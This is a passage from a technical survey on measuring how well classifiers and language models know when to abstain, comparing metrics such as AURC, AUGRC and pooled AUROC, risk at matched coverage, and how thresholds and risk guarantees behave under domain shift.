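Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods for image classifiers on six datasets. Ranking the methods by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of the six. The rankings by both measures were stable across 500 resampled test sets, so chance differences between test images are unlikely to explain the changes.

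DeepGamblers trains a classifier to hold back part of its bet on each picture when it is unsure. On CIFAR-10, its confidence score ranked eighth by AURC but third by AUGRC, while a score based on test-time dropout ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. In the earlier comparison of these two methods, a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled pictures worsened DeepGamblers' AURC. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so it must rank DeepGamblers higher, since DeepGamblers is better on both.

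AUGRC corrected a mistake here only if its definition of good ranking is the right one. Traub and colleagues require a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves while the other stays fixed, and they judge ranking quality by the number of misordered pairs. AURC fails this requirement because it doesn't count all misordered pairs equally. Someone who needs a few very reliable answers could reasonably reject equal counting, and would then no longer consider a ranking with high AUROC but confident errors the better one. The mislabeled pictures are a stronger argument for AUGRC, since no user benefits from penalizing a correct answer.

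The experiments also tested CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur and similar distortions. Corruption raised AUGRC × 1,000 from around 5 to between 60 and 71 for the methods tested, an increase much larger than the differences between methods on the corrupted images. As with AURC, a change in AUGRC between two domains is therefore little evidence about abstention unless the change in accuracy is also known.

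### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues don't correct the area, because a model trained to decline questions by itself has only one coverage value. Changing the reward for abstaining during training hardly changes that value. Across three rewards for TruthRL, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

They therefore measured the trained model's coverage and set the threshold of an ordinary abstention method so that it answered the same number of questions, breaking ties at random. At this matched coverage, neither system can lower its risk just by answering less often, so any difference in risk must come from the answers or from which questions each system declines.

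The exact split comes from following the original model's errors. Abstention training may correct some of them, break some answers that were right, and withhold others:

Errors shown = original errors − net number of answers corrected − original errors withheld

Dividing by the number of answered questions gives the risk formula introduced earlier. The corrected answers measure answering ability. Zhang and colleagues measure distinguishing ability by rejection precision, the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

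Two of the nine combinations show how the parts add up. Both compare TruthRL with semantic entropy applied to the original model.

| | Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 72.70% | 20.07% |
| Risk with semantic entropy | 22.11% | 28.48% |
| Change from better answers | −6.13 points | −1.19 points |
| Change from the choice of questions withheld | +0.23 points | +4.16 points |
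| Risk with TruthRL | 16.21% | 31.45% |

On TriviaQA, TruthRL had much lower risk, although it was slightly worse at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, it had higher risk even though it gave better answers.

Averaged over the nine combinations, TruthRL's risk was 4.36 points lower than the risk with semantic entropy. Better answers lowered risk by about 5.04 points, but TruthRL's choice of which answers to withhold raised it by 0.68, so the benefit of abstention training came mainly from better answers.

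A small difference in rejection precision, such as that between TruthRL's average of 84.29% and semantic entropy's 84.64%, can matter a lot at low coverage. The effect on risk is the difference multiplied by (1 − coverage) / coverage. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B declined about four questions for each one it answered, so a gap of 1.04 points in rejection precision added about four points of risk.

The result also depends on the strength of the comparison method. When confidence was measured as the average probability of the words in the answer, rejection precision was only 59.47%. TruthRL would have seemed far better at deciding when to abstain if compared with that baseline. The result also does not hold for all abstention training. R-Tuning, which trains a model to add to its answer whether it is sure, had an average risk of 28.98% at its own coverage, compared with 23.61% for semantic entropy on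 the untrained model.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models for accuracy alone and used a separate confidence score to decide when to abstain. When that score came from a probe of the model's internal activations, average risk was 1.49 points lower than TruthRL's, and the combination did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This supports their explanation, because a model not trained to abstain could match the advantage of one that was.

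Rejection precision also depends on base accuracy, so it can't replace AUROC in comparisons between domains. Withholding answers at random gives a rejection precision equal to the original error rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published figures imply an error rate of about 80% on PopQA and 40% on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy had a rejection precision of 92.03% on PopQA and 86.83% on TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA figure is much further above chance. Rejection precision can separate abstention from base accuracy when both systems start from the same model, face the same questions and have the same coverage.

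### Should a measure of abstention depend on accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore base accuracy, combine it with ranking quality or report the two separately. Much of the disagreement arises because they are asking different questions.

Si and colleagues hold that a good calibration measure should be insensitive to shifts in accuracy, which is one reason they prefer MacroCE to ECE. When accuracy is very low, lowering every confidence score improves ECE. Ye and colleagues similarly call accuracy and uncertainty orthogonal questions in function calling, and they choose AUROC as the most appropriate measure.

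Separating abstention from base accuracy is sound for comparing two confidence scores on the same answers, but less useful for judging whether a system is fit for use. Method B keeps an AUROC of 0.80 when base accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, but it loses all of its coverage at an 80% accuracy target. A measure that ignores base accuracy doesn't reflect that loss, which matters to anyone who relies on the target.

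Traub and colleagues want a measure that responds to both the answers and the confidence score, because improving either can prevent the harm they are concerned with, undetected errors. They add that the choice of confidence method often affects the classifier too, particularly when the method requires retraining. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) make the related argument that AUROC compares methods fairly only when they use the same prediction model. Otherwise, it can encourage researchers to accept lower accuracy to make errors easier to detect.

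This is a good argument against using AUROC alone to choose between different models, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy should count. Many formulas meet the requirement that a score improve with either factor, as Traub and colleagues acknowledge, and AUGRC is only one of them. It weighs the two factors as it does because it averages over all coverages equally. A company that will answer 30% of questions has no reason to accept that weighting, because its users will never see errors that appear only at higher coverages.

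To find out why one system is better than another, Zhang and colleagues use accuracy and AUROC as separate diagnostics, with risk at matched coverage as the overall result. A single score can hide whether the answers or the abstention improved, and improving each takes different work. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Gu and Hopkins proposed a measure called refinement in 2023 for a similar purpose, to separate the quality of confidence scores from accuracy.

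Ding and colleagues argue that reporting accuracy and AUROC separately may not show which system is better at selective prediction, since one model can have higher accuracy and the other higher AUROC. They conclude that AURC is necessary. Comparing the systems at matched coverage is another way to decide, if the relevant coverage is known. If it isn't, some average over coverages is hard to avoid, and choosing between AURC and AUGRC means choosing how heavily to count confident errors.

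People who hold the three positions would describe the same change differently. Suppose Method B is applied to a new domain where base accuracy falls from 60% to 40% and Method B's shares stay the same.

| Treatment of accuracy | Question it answers | Result for Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Does confidence still separate right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC stays at 0.80 |
| Combine it with ranking | How often does the system show a wrong answer, averaged over coverages? | AUGRC rises from 0.128 to 0.228 |
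| Report it separately | Did the answers or the ranking get worse? | Accuracy falls by 20 points and AUROC doesn't change |

Reporting base accuracy separately also shows when no abstention method could reach a target. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on very rare diseases, and none put the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. One of the models had an AUROC of 0.90 on these cases. But even with a perfect ranking, the most confident 10% of a model's diagnoses could be at most 46% accurate, so no confidence score could reach a target of 50% at that coverage.

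## Scoring a mixture of familiar and new questions

Kamath and colleagues scored every method on pooled test sets, half from SQuAD and half from a new domain. A pooled score depends on how well a method ranks answers within each domain and on whether it ranks SQuAD answers above new-domain ones. The model gets more SQuAD questions right, so a method that only recognises the domain can score well.

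### A score that only names the domain

Suppose a pooled test set has 500 source-domain questions, of which the model gets 80% right, and 500 new-domain questions, of which it gets 40% right. (In the 2020 experiment that pooled SQuAD and NewsQA, the accuracies were 80.95% and 40.45%.) Suppose also that the confidence score is 1 for every source-domain answer and 0 for every new-domain answer. Within each half, all answers tie, so AUROC is 0.5. To calculate AUROC for the pool, we take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and give full credit if the right answer has the higher confidence and half credit if they tie.

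| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain | Source domain | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| New domain | New domain | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Source domain | New domain | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| New domain | Source domain | 20,000 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 170,000 out of 240,000 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.71. The score also gives 50% coverage at 80% accuracy, with the model answering all the questions in the source-domain half. With a random score, the model could not answer any questions at that target.

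If Method A keeps its usual shares of right and wrong answers in both halves, its AUROC is 0.69 in each half and on the pool, and its pooled coverage at 80% accuracy is 37.7%. The domain-only score beats it on both pooled measures, even though Method A is far better within each domain. Method A still has the better AURC (0.231 against 0.261), and only Method A can reach an 85% accuracy target.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUROC into two parts:

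Pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example, λ is 42%, AUROC within the domains is 0.5 and AUROC between them is 0.86, which again gives an overall AUROC of 0.71.

λ gets smaller as a test set pools more groups. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated attempts by AI agents at thousands of tasks. Fewer than 0.07% of the pairs compared two attempts by the same model at the same task. A score based only on each task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but 0.5 within each task. Bulut found a similar contrast when reconstructing a published method that uses the first four tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer will be right. Pooled AUROC was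 0.849, but AUROC within each problem was 0.496.

Pooling two domains is a milder case, because much of the AUROC still comes from pairs within a domain, but it can still change which method scores best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested confidence scores on four sets of questions about sounds and pictures, with base accuracies from about 40% to over 80%. It compared the AUROC on the pooled questions with the average of the four separate AUROCs.

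| Answering model | Confidence score | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | How much sampled answers vary | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | How closely the reasoning matches the sound or picture | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | The model's stated probability of being right | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | A reasoning score selected on validation data | 0.650 | 0.660 |

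For both models, the score that leads on the pool falls slightly behind on the average. The differences in the last column are too small to establish which score is better, but they show that the pooled leads came mostly from ranking easy sets above hard ones.

### A real domain detector

Kamath and colleagues tested a real score of this kind, a domain detector. They built it from the calibrator's random forest, using the same inputs and mixture of training questions.

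| Confidence | AURC × 100 | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | 24.23 | 37.91% | 14.26% |
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| Calibrator | 18.47 | 56.06% | 29.42% |

The detector did worse than MaxProb on all three measures, because it can't identify the new-domain questions that the model would get right.

However, the detector's area is about halfway from that of a random ranking to the best possible one, and MaxProb's is about 64% of the way. The detector also did slightly better than a perfect domain-only score, which has an area of 25.5, and it had some coverage at 90% accuracy, which such a score can't reach. This is probably because the detector's inputs included BERT's probabilities, which carry information about individual answers.

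### Why calibration matters for a pooled ranking

Ranking measures don't change when every answer's confidence is rescaled in the same way. But when two domains are pooled, confidence can be too high in one and too low in the other, which changes the order of the answers. For example, answers with a MaxProb confidence of 0.6 were about 80% accurate on SQuAD and 45% accurate elsewhere, but a single threshold treats them alike. Replacing some new-domain answers near the threshold with SQuAD answers of the same confidence would raise accuracy without lowering coverage.

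If Method B keeps the same shares in both halves of the example pool, it sorts the answers into four groups.

| Group | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain, high confidence | 340 | 94% |
| New domain, high confidence | 220 | 73% |
| Source domain, low confidence | 160 | 50% |
| New domain, low confidence | 280 | 14% |

Now suppose the groups in the new domain all have slightly lower, or all have slightly higher, confidence than the matching groups in the source domain, but every high group still ranks above every low group. AUROC within each domain stays at 0.80, but the pooled results change.

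| Confidence in the new domain | Pooled AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower | 0.87 | 66.7% | 42.1% |
| The same | 0.80 | 62.1% | 0% |
| Slightly higher | 0.73 | 60.9% | 0% |

In the new domains, MaxProb fell by less on average than accuracy did. It was underconfident on SQuAD and overconfident in the new domains. Kamath and colleagues traced the underconfidence to grading, since SQuAD's test questions have several reference answers and its training questions have only one. When they graded the test against a single reference answer, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but stayed overconfident in the new domains.

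The calibrator gave lower confidence to new-domain answers and narrowed the difference between the domains, although it had never seen questions from the unknown domain. Kamath and colleagues note that poor calibration in a new domain causes trouble when questions from that domain are mixed with others, but doesn't imply poor abstention when all the questions come from that domain.

### Changing the mixture

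If this explanation is right, the calibrator's advantage over MaxProb should shrink when the test set contains only one domain. Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions from none to all, in both the test set and the calibrator's training data. The calibrator had a much better AURC than MaxProb when the domains were mixed, but almost the same AURC when all or none of the questions came from SQuAD.

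So most of the calibrator's advantage came from comparing answers across domains. This ability is useful, but a reader could easily take the pooled result as evidence that the calibrator recognises errors within an unfamiliar domain, which is a different ability.

The share of familiar questions also has a large effect on the score. The next table shows the results of applying the domain-only score to different mixtures of the same two domains.

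| Share from the source domain | Base accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 10% | 44% | 0.57 | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 90% | 76% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.50 | 100% |

Knowing a question's domain raises AUROC most when the mixture is fairly even. Coverage at 80% accuracy is the share of source-domain questions, which the researcher chose. The 2020 experiment used equal halves, a choice not based on any estimate of what users ask.

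*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports results on questions about pictures, mixing ordinary and harder questions in varying proportions. It uses data splits from *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023). As the share of harder questions rose, coverage at 1% risk fell for both the paper's method and standard training. The gap between them stayed about the same in percentage points, so the method's relative advantage grew.

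### The 2020 result by domain

An appendix to the 2020 paper reports the share of each method's answers that went to SQuAD questions. At the 80% accuracy target, this share was 61.59% for MaxProb and 67.57% for the calibrator. Multiplying each method's share by its coverage gives the coverage that came from SQuAD, and the rest came from the other questions. Comparing these amounts between methods splits the calibrator's gain in coverage by domain.

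| | MaxProb, 80% target | Calibrator, 80% target | MaxProb, 90% target | Calibrator, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48.2% | 56.1% | 21.1% | 29.4% |
| Part from SQuAD | 29.7 points | 37.9 points | 14.3 points | 23.2 points |
| Part from the new domain | 18.5 points | 18.2 points | 6.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Accuracy on SQuAD answers | 92.45% | 89.09% | 97.42% | 94.35% |
| Accuracy on new-domain answers | 58.00% | 59.55% | 71.20% | 72.30% |

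The entire 7.8-point gain came from SQuAD questions. The calibrator answered slightly fewer new-domain questions than MaxProb, and its accuracy on them was only a point and a half higher. The pattern is the same at the 90% target.

The two rows that split coverage are approximate because they are calculated from averages over many pairings of domains. Recombining the accuracies in the same way gives pooled accuracies of 79.2% and 79.5% instead of 80%. An error of that size could hide a small change in new-domain coverage, but not a gain of several points.

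People who ask a mixture of questions would still get more answers with the calibrator than with MaxProb at the same overall accuracy. By the same calculation, about 78% of the wrong answers shown with MaxProb at the 80% target were to new-domain questions, so these made up most of the errors that the target allows. With the calibrator the figure was about 64%, which left room for more SQuAD answers, including some less certain ones. People who ask only new-domain questions would notice almost no difference, and about four in ten of the answers they saw would be wrong with either method.

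An 80% accuracy target would be much harder to meet on the new domain alone. Even at the stricter threshold for 90% pooled accuracy, both methods answered only about 13% of the new-domain questions and got only 71% to 72% of those right. Reaching 80% on that domain would probably require answering even fewer.

### Gaps between groups

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy and still widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text. On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, lowering average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell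 as the model abstained more.

Low base accuracy is part of the explanation. Jones and colleagues give confidence a positive sign when the answer is right and a negative sign when it is wrong. They prove that if these signed values follow a symmetric bell curve, a stricter confidence threshold raises accuracy in groups with a base accuracy above 50% and lowers it in groups below 50%. In a group below 50%, the curve is centred below zero, so the most confident answers are mostly wrong.

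In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, abstaining with MaxProb raised average accuracy on the new domains from 38.9% to 58.00% at the 80% target and 71.20% at the 90% target. The accuracy gap between SQuAD and the new domains narrowed from 42 points with no abstention to 34 at the 80% target.

Jones and colleagues also compare each method with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. Their classifiers did worse than this reference in the worst groups. Given the base accuracies in the 2020 experiment, such a reference would get about 62% of its new-domain answers right at 80% pooled accuracy. MaxProb and the calibrator were slightly below that, though the averaging could explain a difference this small.

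Coverage also differed between the domains. At the 80% accuracy target, MaxProb answered about 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the new-domain questions, while the calibrator answered 76% and 36%. The calibrator did better on the pool but had the wider gap in coverage. Some gap is appropriate, because more of the new-domain answers were wrong.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found a gap between languages that is harder to justify. They sent 1,000 short requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial classifiers and accepted classifications with a confidence of at least 0.9. When a user asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right category in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English request passed. Overall, 59% of its English classifications passed, compared with 36%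 in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Even among requests that a classifier got right in both English and another language, the English version passed more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

BERT's confidence was too high in new domains, so a shared threshold accepted too many wrong answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the shared threshold instead rejected too many right ones. Calibration error would not have revealed this for gpt-6-luna, because its ECE in every language was within 1.8 points of its English ECE.

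### Pooled scores and scores by domain

The best argument for pooling is that it matches how people use a system. Kamath (2020), in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, points out that a deployed system has no label for whether a question is in-domain, so it has to apply one threshold to every question. Scoring each domain separately allows each its own threshold and can't detect confidences that aren't comparable between domains. All three versions of Method B above have an average AUROC of 0.80, but only one can answer any questions at 90% accuracy.

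A pooled score can hide a domain where a model's confidence is useless, which is the argument for separate scores. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 language models. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 over all subjects, 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance.

Separate scores don't fully remove the effect of difficulty, because a single domain also mixes easy and hard questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared seven language models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. But on the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54, so part of the high English score came from telling easy questions from hard ones. Comparing the languages at equal English difficulty left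 between 54% and 91% of the gap, depending on how Grimbly measured and weighted difficulty. The models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level, so the rest of the gap could reflect either less informative confidence scores or questions that are harder in those languages.

Grimbly's results also show the limits of calibrating each domain separately. To keep their error rate at the English level, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, whereas a perfect ranking would have let them answer 50.8%. Recalibrating each language cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left coverage almost unchanged, because it didn't reorder the answers within a language. The same recalibration could improve a pooled score by making confidences comparable across languages, without improving abstention for speakers of any one language.

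For a system with one threshold, the most informative report gives coverage and accuracy at that threshold, both pooled and for each domain. The AUROC for each domain shows whether a different threshold could help there. If it is close to 0.5, as in the natural science example, moving the threshold will change how many questions the system answers but probably not the accuracy of those answers.

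## When the threshold is set before the new domain is seen

Published figures for coverage at a target accuracy usually use the best threshold chosen in hindsight, which isn't available when a system is deployed. Researchers still report these figures for new domains. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, reports them at seven risk levels from 1% to 30% on five new-domain datasets. A developer who has only source-domain questions must tune the threshold on those and then use it in the new domain.

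### The odds formula

Suppose a developer tunes the threshold so that 80% of the answers shown in the source domain are right. At that threshold the system accepts a share u of all right answers and a share v of all wrong ones. The odds that a shown answer is right are then the base odds multiplied by u / v, as in the acceptance condition. If right answers keep the same distribution of confidence in the new domain, and wrong answers do too, then u and v stay the same and only the base odds change:

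New odds of a right answer = odds(target) × odds(new base accuracy) / odds(old base accuracy)

If the target is 80% and base accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, this gives odds of 4 × 0.667 / 1.5 = 1.78, or an accuracy of 64%.

The formula doesn't depend on the abstention method, so Methods A and B both have 64% accuracy on the questions they answer. For 1,000 questions in the new domain, Method A gives 201 right answers and 113 wrong ones, and Method B gives 331 right and 186 wrong. The next table gives the accuracy any method would have after tuning at a base accuracy of 60%.

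| Target in the source domain | New base accuracy 80% | New base accuracy 40% | New base accuracy 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.2% | 50.9% | 28.0% |
| 80% | 91.4% | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 89.4% | 76.0% |

Accuracy falls by fewer percentage points at stricter targets, but the odds of an error rise by the same factor at every target. If overall accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, that factor is 2.25.

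The formula also shows how to correct the threshold. To get 80% accuracy at a base accuracy of 40%, the developer has to tune for 90% in the source domain. Method A can reach that and would then answer 21.6% of the new questions, but Method B can't. The correction requires the new base accuracy, which the developer doesn't know before seeing the new domain.

### How real shifts depart from the formula

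Confidence distributions also change. The formula can be applied to answers at a single confidence level as well. Kamath and colleagues found 80% accuracy on SQuAD at a MaxProb confidence of 0.6, from which the formula predicts about 37% in the new domains. Actual accuracy was 45%, so it fell somewhat less at that level than fixed distributions would imply.

Varshney and Baral's results for BERT-mini suggest the opposite. Because the two researchers reported risk at the same thresholds on every dataset, their figures can be used to test the formula. The test below treats the answers above the lowest threshold, 0.2, as the full set, and uses the SQuAD results to predict the accuracy of answers above the 0.68 threshold on the other datasets.

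| Dataset | Accuracy above 0.2 | Predicted accuracy above 0.68 | Actual accuracy above 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (source domain) | 67.5% | – | 84.6% |
| RelationExtraction | 55.5% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Natural Questions | 36.2% | 60.0% | 54.7% |
| HotpotQA | 32.3% | 55.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA | 13.3% | 28.9% | 17.4% |
| DROP | 11.5% | 25.6% | 15.0% |

The prediction is nearly right for RelationExtraction but too high for the other datasets, by 14 points on HotpotQA. On those datasets, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than on SQuAD, which lowered accuracy further.

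In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) directly tested one of the formula's two premises. They tuned thresholds for 19 confidence scores to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 other questions. That share is 1 − v, so it doesn't depend on base accuracy. If it differs from the chosen share by more than sampling noise, the confidence distribution of wrong answers has changed. They averaged the gap between the chosen and actual shares over all targets from 0 to 1.

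For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the gap was below 0.05 for 17 of the 19 scores when the 500 tuning questions also came from TriviaQA. When they came from the maths set GSM8K, the gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.30. Semantic entropy and P(True), which is based on asking the model whether its answer is true, both had a gap of 0.035 with the TriviaQA tuning questions. With the GSM8K questions, the gap rose to 0.073 for semantic entropy and 0.255 for P(True), a difference that a test on familiar questions would not have shown.

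A milder shift did less damage. With GPT-4o-mini, 10 of the 16 scores tested had a smaller gap on TriviaQA after tuning on Natural Questions than after tuning on TriviaQA itself. But the measure doesn't include the gap's direction, so we can't tell whether a system would let through too many wrong answers or too few.

Some thresholds transfer well. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a study of long factual texts, tuned thresholds on the LongFact benchmark and applied them to FactScore. Realised risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones. This is consistent with the odds formula when the two sets have similar base accuracies.

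### Scoring the threshold along with the ranking

Effective Reliability, which subtracts c points for each wrong answer, can reflect how well the threshold was chosen. Whitehead and colleagues pick the threshold that maximises the score on validation questions and then apply it to the test set. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* did the same with a test set in which 10% of the questions came from a harder dataset. With c set to 100, MaxProb on the largest model scored −2.46. Refusing every question scores zero, so the best threshold for that test set can't score below zero, and the loss came from the transferred threshold.

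The two kinds of measure also ranked two systems differently. Both systems used the same kind of trained selector, one with a large answering model and the other with a smaller version. The large model had higher hindsight coverage at 1% risk (25.4% against 21.6%) but a lower score at the transferred threshold (10.34 against 10.88). The difference in score is small, but it fits the paper's broader finding that models with better results on familiar questions lose more when the threshold is transferred.

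A newer measure applies to accuracy targets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* defines target calibration error as the average gap between promised and realised risk:

Target calibration error = average of |realised risk − target risk| over a range of targets

For each target risk, the researchers chose the loosest threshold that met it on held-out questions, then measured risk on the test questions. They used targets from 5% to 30%, four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA. The correctness probe predicts whether the answer will be right, and the semantic entropy probe predicts whether semantic entropy will be high. The results given here are averages over the four models on TriviaQA.

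| Confidence score | AUROC | Excess AURC | Target calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.122 | 0.083 |
| Average word probability | 0.646 | 0.217 | 0.189 |

Semantic entropy has the best AUROC and excess AURC, but the correctness probe has the lowest target calibration error. The paper's text ranks semantic entropy first on every measure, which its table contradicts. The probe's lead comes from one model, Gemma, with which semantic entropy had an error of 0.215 and the probe 0.074, although their AUROCs were equal. With the other three models, semantic entropy's error was lower than the probe's or almost the same.

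The metrics often rank the scores differently in the detailed results as well. With Qwen on TriviaQA, a combination of semantic entropy and the correctness probe had the best AUROC (0.910) and excess AURC (0.046). Semantic entropy alone was worse on both, at 0.844 and 0.094, but its target calibration error was lower, at 0.045 against 0.077 for the combination. The paper compares seven scores on each of twelve model-dataset pairs. The score with the lowest target calibration error also had the best AUROC in four of the twelve pairs, and the best excess AURC in seven.

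Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the paper tuned each threshold on about 150 questions and tested it on another 150. Coverage of 20% leaves only about 30 answers, so one error changes risk by more than three percentage points.

The measure also treats excess caution like excess risk, so when the target is 20%, a realised risk of 10% counts the same as one of 30%. If a system answers nothing, the paper uses the model's base error rate as the realised risk, as if the system had answered everything. With Gemma on MedicalQA, six of the seven scores therefore tie at 0.657, although their AUROCs range from 0.634 to 0.789.

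The held-out and test questions in this paper came from the same dataset, so the results don't measure transfer to a new domain. One could calculate the same error with thresholds from a source domain. But if the confidence distributions stayed fixed while base accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, every method that could meet all the targets in the source domain would have an error of about 0.14, however good its ranking.

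### Thresholds with a guaranteed risk

A threshold tuned to meet a target exactly will miss it about half the time, even in the same domain. If 20% of the accepted held-out answers are wrong, the true risk is roughly as likely to be above 20% as below it. Guaranteed-risk methods leave a margin for this by accepting a threshold only if a calculated upper bound on the true risk is within the target.

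The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose k of the m accepted held-out answers are wrong, and the developer tolerates a probability δ that the guarantee fails. The bound b is the risk at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

P(at most k errors among m answers, if the risk is b) = δ

On 1,000 held-out questions, Method A's threshold for 80% accuracy accepts about 377 answers, of which 75 are wrong. With δ at 5%, the upper bound on risk is about 24%, so this threshold fails a 20% risk target and the system has to answer fewer questions. Even with no errors, the system needs 29 accepted held-out answers to guarantee 10% risk at the same δ, and 299 to guarantee 1%.

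Trying many thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) found the threshold by binary search and divided δ equally among the steps. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 held-out images, 13 search steps and δ set to 0.1%. With a 1% risk target, the classifier labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Test risk stayed below the bound at all six targets.

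Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, apply the same approach to question answering. Their system accepts an answer when an uncertainty score, such as semantic entropy, is low enough, and it uses the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target. They don't divide δ among thresholds, and instead rely on the assumption that risk typically rises as the threshold loosens. In the ten-answer example, risk doesn't always rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) avoids this assumption and bases its guarantee on how little the chosen threshold depends on any one held-out question.

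With Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA and a 15% risk target, COIN had an actual risk of 12.6% when tuned on half of the data and 10.2% when tuned on a tenth. With the same model and target on CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers, while an earlier method with a risk guarantee kept 49%.

These realised risks are averages, so they don't show how often a trial exceeded its target. The average share of right answers kept gives an indication, because Wang and colleagues counted the share as zero in any trial whose realised risk was over the target. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 25% target, the average was 0.92 with a looser bound and 0.79 with Clopper–Pearson. Before any trials are counted as zero, the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound keeps at least as many right answers on the same data. Its lower average must therefore come from trials that exceeded the target, which made up at least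 13% of the total, compared with a δ of 5%. Some of the excess may come from the test sets, since the guarantee concerns the true risk and a finite sample only estimates it.

### When the premise fails

All these guarantees assume that held-out and future questions come from the same distribution. COIN's main experiments meet this condition by splitting each dataset at random. A new domain violates this assumption, and collecting more source-domain questions doesn't help, because they only make the estimate of source-domain risk more precise. Even if that risk is known to be exactly 20% at a base accuracy of 60%, the odds formula gives a risk of 36% at a base accuracy of 40%.

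Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested several ways the premise can fail. They set a 10% risk target with δ at 5% and used ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In one test, the held-out set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while half of the test questions were hard. The table gives the share of trials in which realised risk exceeded 10%. Which questions count as hard depends on the answering model's confidence in the third column and on another model's confidence in the last.

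| Model | Same mixture | More hard questions, own confidence | More hard questions, another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

The failure rates in the first column are already above 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small held-out set of about 586 questions, but choosing among 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them probably contributes. A moderate change in difficulty raised the failure rate well above that level for every model. In the test based on the model's own confidence, setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level cut the rates to 0%, 0% and 11%. This works only if new questions belong to groups the developer has already seen.

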